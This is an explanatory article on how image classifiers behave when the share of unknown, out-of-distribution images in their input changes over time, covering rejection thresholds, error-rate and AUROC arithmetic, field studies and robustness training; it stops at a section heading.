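# Image classifiers under distribution shift when the share of unknown images changes over time

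## What does it mean for the share of unknown images to change?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a list. Before training, engineers fix the list and collect example photographs for each label. They then train a neural network until it labels most of those examples correctly. The labels on the list are the known classes. In use, the classifier also receives photographs that belong to none of these classes. Researchers call these unknown, out-of-distribution (OOD), novel or open-set images. The unknown share is the fraction of incoming photographs that are unknown in a given period, and it can change from week to week even if the classifier stays the same. Any mismatch between the training data and the data a system receives in use is called distribution shift, and a changing unknown share is one form of it.

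Shopping sites are a concrete example. *Visual Search at Alibaba* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2018) describes Pailitao, an app that finds products on the Taobao marketplace from a photograph and averaged more than 17 million users a day in 2017. Users can take a photograph or upload one from any source. The software first assigns it to one of 14 broad categories, such as shoes, dresses or bags, to narrow the search. *Visual Search at eBay* (2017) describes a similar system on Close5, eBay's site for local sales. When a seller posted a photograph with no description, the software predicted a category so that text searches could find the listing. Shopify now uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, along with a product taxonomy, which is still a list of categories that people wrote in advance.

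Suppose a simplified site has three categories (shoes, dresses and bags) and a user uploads a picture of a dog. A closed-set classifier must give every input one of the known labels, so it might label the dog as shoes, and the user would see a page of shoes. No one could tell from the label alone that the picture wasn't of a real shoe.

Specialist lists have the same problem. In *E-Waste-Bench*, Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) collected photographs of retired data-centre hardware and defined 24 classes of part. Human annotators marked 2,061 of the 9,761 scored test photographs, or 21%, as "none", meaning that they fit none of the classes. About four in five of those 2,061 had a model-made label that named a class. This somewhat overstates how often the model-made labels fail on unknown images, because the researchers used those same labels to draw the test photographs class by class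 and deliberately included disputed ones. Human annotators also disagreed with each other. In 15% of cases where two of them labelled the same photograph, one named a part and the other answered "none". Whether an image is unknown is partly a judgement, which makes any measured unknown share imprecise.

### From raw scores to probabilities

For each photograph the network computes one raw score per known class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities in two steps: it raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and it divides each result by the total. For class k with logit z_k,

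p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where j runs over the known classes.

Some invented numbers for the three-category site:

| Photograph | Logits (shoe, dress, bag) | Probabilities (shoe, dress, bag) |
|---|---|---|
| A shoe | 6, 1, 0 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |
| A dog | 2, 0, −1 | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% |
| Another dog | −8, −10, −11 | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% |

The denominator sums over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to one, leaving none for "something else". All three logits in the last row are very low, but they give the same probabilities as the row above because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same in both rows. The 84.4% is at best the probability that the picture shows a shoe, given that it shows a shoe, a dress or a bag.

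In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities.

One remedy is to add an "other" category and train on examples of it. Lobandi and colleagues did this with 370,665 photographs that show no data-centre part. This helps with the kinds of things in those photographs, but no collection covers everything people might photograph.

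### Rejection and its two errors

The other remedy is to let the classifier decline to label an image. It computes an unknown score u(x), which is higher when image x looks less like the known classes, and rejects the image if u(x) is above a threshold τ. Otherwise it returns the most probable label. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability as their baseline, which amounts to setting u(x) = 1 − max p_k(x). The threshold works the same way with other scores. In the table above, the shoe scores 0.009 and both dogs score 0.156, so a threshold of 0.10 keeps the shoe and rejects the dogs. It would also reject a blurred shoe that scored 0.30.

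So there are two ways to be wrong:

- The false acceptance rate is the fraction of unknown images that receive a known label: P(u(x) ≤ τ | x is unknown).
- The false rejection rate is the fraction of known-class images that the system rejects: P(u(x) > τ | x is of a known class).

Raising τ reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. At the extreme, a closed-set classifier accepts every image, so its false acceptance rate is 100% and its false rejection rate is zero.

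Research papers often report a "false positive rate" instead, but the term is ambiguous. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the fraction of unknown images accepted as known, which is the false acceptance rate. A researcher who counts unknown images as the positives would use the same term for the false rejection rate. The common benchmark figure FPR95 follows the first convention and is the false acceptance rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images.

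A threshold can also catch an image whose class is on the list, such as a photograph of a shoe that looks partly like a bag, because its top probability is low. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) distinguishes classification with a reject option, which assumes that every input belongs to a known class and declines the doubtful ones, from open-set recognition, which has to deal with classes that were absent from training. A system with one score and one threshold groups doubtful images of known classes together with images of unknown classes.

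AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates a score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unknown image gets a higher unknown score than a random known-class image. Suppose three unknown images score 0.40, 0.16 and 0.03, and two known-class images score 0.05 and 0.01. The unknown image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 50%. In the noise experiment, the AUROC was 90% even though average confidence on pure noise was 91%, because AUROC depends only on the ordering of scores and real digits mostly got even higher confidence.

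None of these three definitions depends on the unknown share. Each error rate is calculated within one group of images, and AUROC compares one image from each group, regardless of the groups' sizes. Some other measures do depend on the unknown share. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, on which a useless detector scores roughly the share of whichever group counts as positive. This makes it hard to compare areas from test sets with different unknown shares.

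### The stream as a mixture

Let π_t be the unknown share in period t. The images arriving in that period then follow a mixture of two distributions:

P_t(x) = (1 − π_t)·P_known(x) + π_t·P_unknown(x)

At time t, an image in this stream comes from the unknown group with probability π_t and from the known group otherwise. Katz-Samuels and colleagues use the same mixture without the time index, which they take from Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model.

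Any average over the stream is weighted by the shares of known-class and unknown images. If a fixed classifier has an error rate of M_known on known-class images and M_unknown on unknown ones, its overall error rate is (1 − π_t)·M_known + π_t·M_unknown, where π_t is the share of unknown images at time t. As π_t changes, the overall rate changes linearly between M_known and M_unknown, even though the classifier treats each image as it did before. This no longer holds for a classifier that learns from the stream, because test-time adaptation, which updates a deployed model on the unlabelled images it receives, can change M_known and M_unknown themselves.

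Most experiments hold π constant at a value chosen for convenience. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) uses 0.1 by default, on the grounds that most data in practice would belong to known classes, and varies it between 0.05 and 1.0 in a side analysis. Work on test-time adaptation has usually set π to 0.5 in every batch. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) instead compares 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and points out that in real use a whole batch could be unknown. These experimental settings give little idea of the share of unknown images that a shopping site actually receives.

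The share is also only one of the things that can change. Splitting the known part by class, with q_t(k) for the fraction of known-class images that belong to class k, gives

P_t(x) = (1 − π_t)·Σ_k q_t(k)·p_t(x | k) + π_t·P_unknown,t(x)

and each of four changes now has its own symbol.

| What changes | Symbol | On the shopping site | What it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unknown share | π_t | A craze brings in pet photographs, of the same sort as before | Averages over the stream |
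| The kind of unknown image | P_unknown,t | Users switch from pets to belts and scarves | False acceptance rate, AUROC |
| The look of the known classes | p_t(x given k) | Dim phone pictures replace studio pictures | Accuracy on known classes, false rejection rate, AUROC |
| The balance among known classes | q_t(k) | More boots in winter, fewer sandals | The same three, if some classes are harder than others |

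Researchers usually divide unknown images into near unknowns, which look similar to the known classes, and far unknowns, which look very different. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Li and Shelhamer use images from the related set CIFAR-100 as near unknowns and pictures of house numbers as far unknowns. Similarity can refer to appearance or to meaning. A cake shaped like a handbag is close to the class "bag" in appearance but far from it in meaning. *Large Scale Open Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (2023) criticizes an earlier test protocol for separating unknown images by visual similarity alone. If the unknown images at a site shift from far to near, the classifier will accept more of them at the same threshold, even when π_t is constant.

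A change in the look of the known classes is covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a dog in a raincoat, which is still a dog, and contrasts it with a fox shown to a classifier that knows only dogs and cats. Much of the literature calls both cases "out-of-distribution". *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) gives each its own share in a three-part mixture. A driving system trained in sunshine should label a car in snow, which belongs to one part, and reject a deer, which belongs to another. Only the share of the deer's part corresponds to π_t, so readers need to check what a paper's "OOD ratio" counts before comparing it with an unknown share.

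Changes in the balance among known classes are studied under the name label shift. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) begins with the example of a diagnostic system. Statistical methods can correct for changes in the prevalence of each disease if its symptoms stay the same, but these methods fail when a new disease such as COVID-19 appears. The paper's formal setting allows the balance among known classes and the share of unknown images to change at the same time, but assumes that the appearance of each known class stays the same.

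In practice, several of the four tend to change at once. Lobandi and colleagues report accuracy of 64.3% over their whole test set and 42.1% on marketplace and auction photographs. Those photographs plausibly look different, but their proportions of parts and of "none" images may also differ, and an overall accuracy figure cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### Openness counts classes

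Researchers had a number for how "open" a recognition problem is well before this mixture came into use for classifiers. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, defined

openness = 1 − √( 2·|training classes| / (|testing classes| + |target classes|) )

where the bars mean "number of" and the target classes are those that the system has to identify. Zero means a completely closed problem. Geng and colleagues found a flaw: with 3 target, 10 training and 15 testing classes the formula gives about −5%, which makes no sense. Their correction puts the number of training classes in place of the number of target classes. When the system has to identify every class it trained on, the two versions agree.

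Both versions of openness count classes and ignore how many images each class contributes. If a site has 14 known classes and one new class fills half the stream, there are 15 testing classes and openness is 1 − √(28/29), or 1.7%, while the unknown share is 50%. If instead a thousand new classes together fill one hundredth of the stream, openness is 1 − √(28/1028), or 83.5%, while the unknown share is 1%. Openness describes the variety of classes that might appear, which is relevant to how hard rejection is, but it does not track the week-to-week changes in the unknown share.

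### Where the question comes from

Jafarzadeh, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) posed the question in the form used here in *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment*. Their opening example is a shopping or social-media site that sorts uploads into predefined classes and pays people to watch for a drop in quality, since the uploads have no labels. They write the unknown share as ρ, let it change over time, and state that no earlier work had addressed classifier reliability under such a change. Their experiments test monitoring: the share jumps from 1% to between 2% and 25%, and an algorithm has to detect the change. All the tests use the same 1,000 known and 166 unknown classes, so openness stays at 3.9%. They set aside the balance among known classes by assuming that a well-trained network makes errors at similar rates on all of them, which is often untrue.

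In their review of related work, Jafarzadeh and colleagues write that training for robustness can help a classifier cope with variation in the known classes, but that in practice "robustness degrades when the ratio of OOD images to other images increases". They give no measurement or citation for this claim, which can be read in two ways. It could mean that average performance falls because more of the stream consists of images the classifier could never get right, as the mixture formula predicts for a fixed closed-set classifier. Or it could mean that the classifier gets worse at images it used to handle, which would require the unknown images to change the classifier somehow. Later sections test both readings. Jafarzadeh and colleagues also hold that a classifier stays reliable if ρ is constant or falls. This is doubtful once the system rejects images, because at a fixed threshold, known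 images rejected by mistake make up a larger share of all rejections as the share of unknown images in the stream falls.

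## How much does performance fall as the share of unknown images grows?

A closed-set classifier gets every unknown image wrong, because none of its labels fits. If A is its accuracy on known-class images, the mixture formula gives its accuracy over the whole stream as

(1 − π)·A + π·0 = (1 − π)·A

Suppose A, the accuracy on known-class images, is 80%. If the unknown share jumps from 1% to 25%, the largest jump that Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested, accuracy over the stream falls from 79.2% to 60%, even though A stays the same. So the milder reading of their remark about robustness, that the average falls because the stream contains more images the classifier cannot label correctly, is enough to explain a large drop.

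A closed-set classifier's accuracy over the stream falls in proportion to the unknown share, π. When π is 25%, the classifier loses a quarter of its correct labels, whether its accuracy on known classes, A, is 60% or 95%. A change in π alone therefore can't reverse the order of two closed-set classifiers, but improving either one helps less as π grows. At π = 50%, one extra point of accuracy on known classes adds half a point over the stream.

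An overall accuracy of 60% could also come from a classifier with A = 60% and no unknown images. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to label a sample and mark which images are unknown. This matters for the field studies below because most report a fall in accuracy but few count unknown images.

### With the option to reject

Rejection splits the stream into four groups. Write FR for the false rejection rate, FA for the false acceptance rate, and B for the accuracy on those known-class images that the system accepts. As fractions of all incoming images, the groups are:

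| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | (1 − π)(1 − FR) | (1 − π)·FR |
| Unknown | π·FA | π(1 − FA) |

Every accepted unknown image carries a wrong label, and so does a fraction 1 − B of the accepted known-class images. That gives three quantities that matter to whoever runs the system:

- Wrong labels among accepted images: [(1 − π)(1 − FR)(1 − B) + π·FA] / [(1 − π)(1 − FR) + π·FA]
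- Truly unknown images among the rejected, also called the precision of rejection: π(1 − FA) / [π(1 − FA) + (1 − π)·FR]
- Rejections to review per N images: N·[(1 − π)·FR + π(1 − FA)]

This invented example uses FR = 5%, FA = 50% and B = 82%. Only π changes, while the threshold, the appearance of the known classes and the kind of unknown image stay the same.

| Per 10,000 images | π = 1% | π = 25% | π = 50% |
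|---|---|---|---|
| Known class, accepted | 9,405 | 7,125 | 4,750 |
| Of those, mislabelled | 1,693 | 1,283 | 855 |
| Unknown, accepted | 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| Known class, rejected | 495 | 375 | 250 |
| Unknown, rejected | 50 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| **Wrong labels among accepted** | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| **Truly unknown among rejected** | 9% | 77% | 91% |
| **Rejections to review** | 545 | 1,625 | 2,750 |

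As π rises, more of the accepted labels are wrong, and a larger share of the wrong labels comes from unknown images. At π = 1%, unknown images account for only 50 of the 1,743 wrong labels, so halving the false acceptance rate would barely change the error rate, and the engineers would do better to work on the known classes. Unknown images account for about half of the wrong labels at π = 25% and about three quarters at π = 50%. At π = 50%, halving the false acceptance rate cuts the error among accepted images from 46% to 35%.

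Rejection lowers the error rate even when it misses half of the unknown images. If the classifier would have labelled 40% of the rejected known-class images correctly when forced to answer, its accuracy on all known-class images would be about 80%. Rejection would then reduce the error rate from 21% to 18% at the first share, from 40% to 30% at the second and from 60% to 46% at the third. Part of that reduction depends on sending a person some known-class images that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

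By contrast, a rejected image is more likely to be unknown as π rises. The odds that it is unknown equal the odds in the stream, π/(1 − π), multiplied by (1 − FA)/FR. In the example, the multiplier is 0.50/0.05 = 10. At π = 1%, this raises the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 10, so a reviewer opens roughly eleven rejected images, on average, to find one unknown. Half of the rejected images are unknown when π reaches one eleventh, or 9.1%.

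When the unknown share is low, the false rejection rate limits precision. At π = 1%, even a detector that caught every unknown image (FA = 0) would have a precision of only 17%, because out of 10,000 images it would reject 100 correctly and 495 falsely. As the unknown share falls, the accepted labels become more accurate, but ordinary shoes and dresses make up more of the review queue.

The review queue grows linearly with the unknown share π. The third formula rearranges to N·[FR + π(1 − FA − FR)], which in the example is 500 rejections plus 45 for every percentage point of unknown share. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each rejection, the work per 10,000 images rises from 3 hours at π = 1% to 9 hours at 25% and just over 15 hours at 50%. A team staffed for the workload at 1% will fall behind as the share rises, even though the system is working as designed. The operator could move the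 threshold instead, as a later section discusses.

Error rates like these do occur. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested two published scoring methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10. At a threshold that rejected 5% of known-class images, ODIN, which builds on the top softmax probability, accepted 51% of pictures of house numbers, even though its AUROC on those pictures was 90%. The other method, SNGP, accepted 5%.

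ODIN's false acceptance rate also depended heavily on what the unknown images showed. At the same threshold, it accepted 11% of the scene images from LSUN. In a stream of 10,000 images with π = 25%, 285 unknown images would get through if they were scenes, compared with 1,273 if they were house numbers. Even if all 10,000 images were scenes, only 1,140 would get through. A change in the kind of unknown image can therefore do more harm than any change in their share, and the arithmetic above holds only while the kind stays the same.

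### Which metrics depend on the mix

AUROC doesn't depend on the number of known or unknown images. In the earlier example, the unknown images scored 0.40, 0.16 and 0.03, the known ones scored 0.05 and 0.01, and the AUROC was 83%. Copying each unknown image once raises π from 60% to 75%. The unknown image then has the higher score in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is still 83%.

Precision does change with the share of unknown images. At a threshold of 0.04, the system rejects two unknown images and one known image, so precision is 67%. After the copying, it rejects four unknown images and the same known one, so precision is 80%. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the fraction of the positive group that the detector finds) for every possible threshold. If the precision at each level of recall depends on π, so does the area under the curve.

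Comparing precision-recall areas can be misleading when the share of unknown images differs between tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their digit classifier on equal numbers of digits and letters from various typefaces. The AUROC was 85%, and the precision-recall area, with known images as the positive group, was 86%. When they tested it against five sources of unknown images pooled together, the AUROC was higher, at 91%, but the area was lower, at 76%. Digits made up a fifth of this test set instead of half, so a useless detector would have scored an area of 20% instead of 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel print this chance level next to every area, which lets readers allow for it. The unknown share in their image experiments ranged from 48% to 80%.

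They still report the area under the precision-recall curve because AUROC has its own limitation when one group is much larger than the other. An operator with a review queue wants to know what share of rejected images are actually unknown. AUROC doesn't measure this for any particular mix of known and unknown images, but precision does if the test set has roughly the same mix as the deployment. Precision becomes misleading when somebody chooses the test mix for convenience and a reader applies the result to a stream with a different mix.

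Medical benchmarks are an extreme case. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) combines 14 datasets into three tests, on tissue slides, keyhole-surgery video and brain scans, and compares 24 ways of computing an unknown score. Each test compares one set of familiar images with several other sets, some with unfamiliar content and some with familiar content that looks different. On average, each of these other sets is 24 times as large as the familiar set for tissue slides, 59 times for surgery and 3 times for brain scans. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that in clinics, familiar images usually far outnumber the rare unfamiliar ones.

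In the surgery test, the classifier names the instrument in a frame from a gall-bladder operation. One set of unknown images, Cholec80, has about 74,000 frames of other instruments, most of them in the test portion. Another, EndoSeg15, contributes 120 test frames from bowel surgery. There are 427 known test frames. The results for the top softmax probability, the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline, were:

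| Unknown set | Approximate unknown share | AUROC | Precision-recall area, unknown as positive | Precision-recall area, known as positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholec80 | 99% | 62% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| EndoSeg15 | 22% | 54% | 22.9% | 79.3% |

All four areas are close to what random guessing would score. The 99.6% is high mostly because nearly every frame in the test was unknown. The two sets also differ in content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the mix, but AUROC differs much less between them than the areas do.

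Gutbrod and colleagues recognise the problem and combine the two areas into a harmonic mean, which is low if either area is low. The harmonic mean still depends on the mix of known and unknown images. Calculated from the figures in the table, it is about 2% for Cholec80 and 36% for EndoSeg15, although the baseline ranks the Cholec80 frames slightly better.

We can learn something about a clinic from the same benchmark if we separate the error rates from the mix of known and unknown images. MDSEns, the benchmark's best method overall, compares an image's features at several layers of the network with those of the training images. On Cholec80 it has an AUROC of 97%, a precision-recall area of 99.97% with unknown images as the positive class, and an "FPR@95" of 15%. Gutbrod and colleagues define FPR@95 as most papers do, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images. But every value in that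 column is a multiple of 1/427, and there are 427 known test frames, so the figure must be a fraction of known images. It is presumably the share of known images falsely rejected at a threshold that rejects 95% of unknown ones.

On that reading, if 1% of a hospital's 10,000 frames were unknown, the system would reject 95 of the 100 unknown frames and 1,484 of the 9,900 known ones. Only 6% of the rejected frames would be unknown. With the benchmark's own mix of frames, the same threshold puts that share above 99%.

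The MDSEns results also show how easily a benchmark can mix differences in content with differences in appearance. In the tissue-slide test, the method's AUROC was between 98.9% and 99.7% on five sets of unfamiliar tumours whose slides also differed in scanner or staining. On the two sets from the same institute as the known slides, with the same scanner and staining, it was 71.5% and 73.8%. The method seems to rely heavily on differences in scanner and staining. A hospital that bought a new scanner might therefore see a sudden rise in rejected images even if its patients' diseases had not changed.

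Some of the scores are worse than chance at separating known images from unknown ones. Among frames that the surgery classifier labelled "grasper", the average top probability was 79% for known frames and 94% for unknown frames from EndoSeg18, a set of robotic operations on pigs. The baseline's AUROC on that set was 35%, where chance is 50%. If a system rejects known images more often than unknown ones, the multiplier in the odds calculation drops below one, and the accepted images contain a larger share of unknowns than the stream does.

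### What changed in the field

Several groups have followed image classifiers over months or years, but none of the studies below reports the share of unknown images over time alongside the classifier's accuracy. In some studies the researchers deliberately removed unknown images, and in others unknown images arrived together with other changes.

Dated photographs give the cleanest measurement of covariate shift. In *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025) collected 951,176 pictures uploaded to Flickr between 2007 and 2020. They sorted the pictures into 107 classes and five two-year periods, then trained a classifier on one period and tested it on the others. Each test set had 80 pictures per class, so the class balance stayed constant.

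Accuracy generally fell as the gap between the periods grew. With 200 training pictures per class and period, the biggest loss was 7.2% using features from DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, 9.0% using a network trained on the smaller ImageNet collection, and 5.5% using one trained on pictures and captions together. Manufactured objects such as cars and laptops changed more than lions did.

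Pégeot and colleagues included no unknown images in this experiment because they kept the class list fixed to make the periods comparable. They suggest adding classes that appear over time as future work. A closed-set classifier with 90% accuracy on known classes would lose 7.2 percentage points if the unknown share rose from zero to 8%. A modest inflow of unknown images could therefore lower accuracy by as much as the worst drop they report from a decade of changing designs, at least for a classifier built on strong general-purpose features.

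Camera traps photograph any animal that walks past, so they should be a good source of unknown images. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 546 traps, each followed for at least six months in intervals of about 30 days or longer. It reports large changes in both backgrounds and species from one interval to the next. BioCLIP 2, a model that can name more than 800,000 species without training at the site, exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 traps and scored between 50% and 80% at 162.

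For the main experiments, though, Jeon and colleagues assume that the species at each trap are known beforehand. They also keep only pictures in which a separate detector detects an animal with high confidence, remove people and vehicles, and exclude any species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval. These steps are sensible for studying species recognition, but together they remove most of what would count as unknown, such as three pictures in a month of a fox at a site where nobody had seen one. Accuracy is averaged over species, so the balance among known classes doesn't directly affect it either. That leaves covariate shift, plus any harm that unbalanced training data does to models the researchers retrain at the site, which a later section covers.

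The measured fall is larger for plankton. In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 29,499 pictures from an underwater camera in Greifensee, a Swiss lake. They then labelled pictures from ten other days, up to 1,000 per day, taken by the same camera at the same depth. The accuracy of one network, a MobileNet, fell from 92% on the original test set to 77% on the new days. Their best combination of networks reached 83% on the new days.

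A closed-set classifier would also drop from 92% to 77% if 16% of the new pictures were unknown, since 1 − 77/92 is 0.16. Chen and colleagues could rule that out because they had labelled the pictures and their 35 classes include "dirt", "unknown" and "unknown plankton", which give a correct label to pictures that would be unknown images elsewhere. A change in the amount of junk is therefore a change in the balance among classes, which they measured for each day. They also added junk pictures to the training data to bring the proportion of junk closer to that of a typical monitoring day.

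They conclude that most of the drop came from changes in how the classes looked, caused by changes in the organisms, the light or the water, and less from changes in abundance. This is good evidence that covariate shift can lower performance by 15 points in an ordinary deployment. It is weak evidence about the effect of a rising unknown share, since they chose a lake where new species are rare and avoided days with algal blooms.

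The unknown share probably matters more elsewhere. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, note that cameras in natural waters pick up many particles that aren't plankton, as well as species missing from the training set, and that species differ between regions. They regard this as one reason laboratories have been slow to adopt classifiers with high published accuracy. Their experiments test how well three methods reject unknown images, but not how the share of these images changes from month to month.

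The COVID-19 pandemic comes closest to a natural experiment in which a new class arrived on a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) uses 239,235 chest X-rays taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Its average AUROC stayed about level through the first wave, but a statistical test that compared the images and the classifier's outputs with earlier ones detected a change after a delay.

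This result doesn't show that the new disease did no harm. The AUROC in this study measures how well the classifier ranks X-rays with a given finding above those without it, not how well it detects unknown images. Like any AUROC, it doesn't depend directly on how common each group is. More importantly, the reference labels covered the same 14 findings, which software had extracted from the radiologists' reports. A classifier that labelled a COVID-19 case "pneumonia" could therefore be scored as correct, without being penalised for missing that the disease was new. Whether such an X-ray counts as an unknown image depends on the classifier's purpose. It is unknown if the classifier is meant to name diagnoses, because it belongs to none of the classes, but not if the classifier is meant to list visible findings, because cloudy lungs are a familiar finding.

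Kore and colleagues also report that patients with other illnesses stayed away at the same time, which would raise the unknown share by itself. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show the new disease and the other 950 fall by half, the share rises from 5% to 9.5% with no extra cases. The study plots daily COVID-19 hospitalisations next to the AUROC, so readers can roughly infer when the share rose. But it doesn't give the fraction of X-rays that showed the disease, and it can't separate the effect of new patients on the share from the effect of missing ones.

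Eye screening is different because the system already rejects some images. Screening programmes photograph the retina to look for damage from diabetes, and label a photograph ungradable if it is too poor to judge. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed such a system and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. This is evidence about how images come to look different from the training data (covariate shift).

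A later Thai trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, gives an idea of the workload. Of 7,651 patients, 2,412 (31.5%) were referred for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Because the total combines all four reasons, it doesn't show how many images were ungradable or how many eyes had a disease outside the system's list. Specialists also reviewed every image as a safeguard.

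*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that 7.6% of the people screened had an ungradable image and no result from a follow-up examination with a microscope. Of 3,567 people whose first screening was ungradable, 61.6% had no retinopathy at the next one, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% were ungradable again. This suggests that more than seven in ten belonged to an ordinary class from the start, though some eyes may have changed between screenings. People with ungradable images were also older, averaging 72, so a clinic could see more of them because its patients were ageing.

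Most of these images are therefore poor pictures of known classes, so an ungradable rate is a bad substitute for an unknown share. The rejection rate is ambiguous in the same way. With the error rates of the invented example, a system that rejects 7.6% of its images would have an unknown share of 5.8%. But it would reject just as many with no unknown images if a dirty lens had raised its false rejection rate from 5% to 7.6%.

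## Does training for robustness help with unknown images?

A dirty lens, a new scanner or a dim phone camera changes how the known classes look. Engineers can prepare a classifier for such changes by training it on altered images before they deploy it. The main methods are data augmentation, adversarial training and stability training. All three build on the ordinary training loss, −log p_y(x), where p_y(x) is the probability the network gives to the correct label y of image x. The loss is near zero when this probability is near one.

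### How the methods work

In data augmentation, the training program randomly alters each photograph, for instance by cropping it, blurring it or shifting its colours, and keeps the label. The network learns to give the same label to a shoe, half a shoe and a blurred shoe. A popular version called AugMix blends several altered copies of the same photograph.

MixUp and CutMix are forms of augmentation that change the label too. MixUp averages two photographs pixel by pixel and averages their labels with the same weights:

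x̃ = λ·x_i + (1 − λ)·x_j and ỹ = λ·y_i + (1 − λ)·y_j, with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Mixup blends two images and their labels, so a blend of 70% shoe and 30% bag has the target "70% shoe, 0% dress, 30% bag". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photograph onto another and weights the labels by area. Both methods discourage extreme confidence and usually raise accuracy. But the targets still add up to one over the known classes, so even a very strange composite of a shoe and a bag is labeled as part shoe and part bag rather than as unknown.

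Adversarial training prepares for the worst small alteration instead of a random one. At each step, a simulated attacker works out which way to nudge every pixel so that the loss rises, nudges them, and repeats this several times within a fixed limit ε. The training program then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log p_y(x + δ) ]

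*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses ten such nudges and lets each pixel value move by at most 8 on a scale of 255, a change people can barely see. It also tests a variant called TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered image and adds a penalty if the attack changes the network's output.

Stability training has the same shape as TRADES, but with ordinary distortions in place of an attacker. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, designed it for the small changes that compression, rescaling and cropping cause. The loss is

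−log p_y(x) + α·D(p(x), p(x′))

where x′ is a distorted copy of x, D measures how far apart the two outputs are, and α sets the weight of the penalty. On ImageNet, a large photo collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, found that it matched or beat augmentation for some transformations. It also held up better against distortions that were absent from training.

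A photograph of a dog on the shopping site has no correct label, so the term −log p_y(x) is undefined for it. The stability penalty needs no label, so engineers could apply it to dogs as well, but a network that calls both the sharp and the blurred photo "shoes" incurs no penalty. If these methods help with unknown images, they must do so indirectly, through better features or more reliable probabilities.

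Training ends before deployment, so a later rise in the share of unknown images can't undo it. As long as the network's weights stay fixed, the remark by Jafarzadeh and colleagues can be true only in its milder reading, which is about the average over the stream.

### The case that a better classifier is enough

In 2021 the indirect benefit looked large. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained three kinds of classifier on small benchmarks, holding back some classes to serve as unknowns. Accuracy on the known classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones.

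They then compared networks of several designs on ImageNet, taking unknown images from 2,000 other classes in the larger ImageNet database. The correlation was 0.88 for the 1,000 classes closest in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for the 1,000 most distant. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, the correlation was at least 0.99 for both groups of classes.

Vaze and colleagues also deliberately raised accuracy, and detection of unknown images improved. On a benchmark with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, the published AUROC of the top softmax probability was 57.7%, not far above chance. Longer training, stronger augmentation and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct label slightly below 100%, raised it to 82.7%, higher than the specialised methods of the time had reported.

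Their explanation relies on calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. With unlimited data, the usual training loss leads to perfect calibration, so a network with a lower test error should be better calibrated. Its low confidence should then be a better sign that an image is unknown.

Calibration compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy on images from the known classes, so good calibration doesn't guarantee low confidence on unknown images. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on shoes, dresses and bags and still be 99% confident that a dog is a shoe.

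*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, also found that higher accuracy went with better detection on small datasets, but with worse detection on large ones.

### 56 versions of one network

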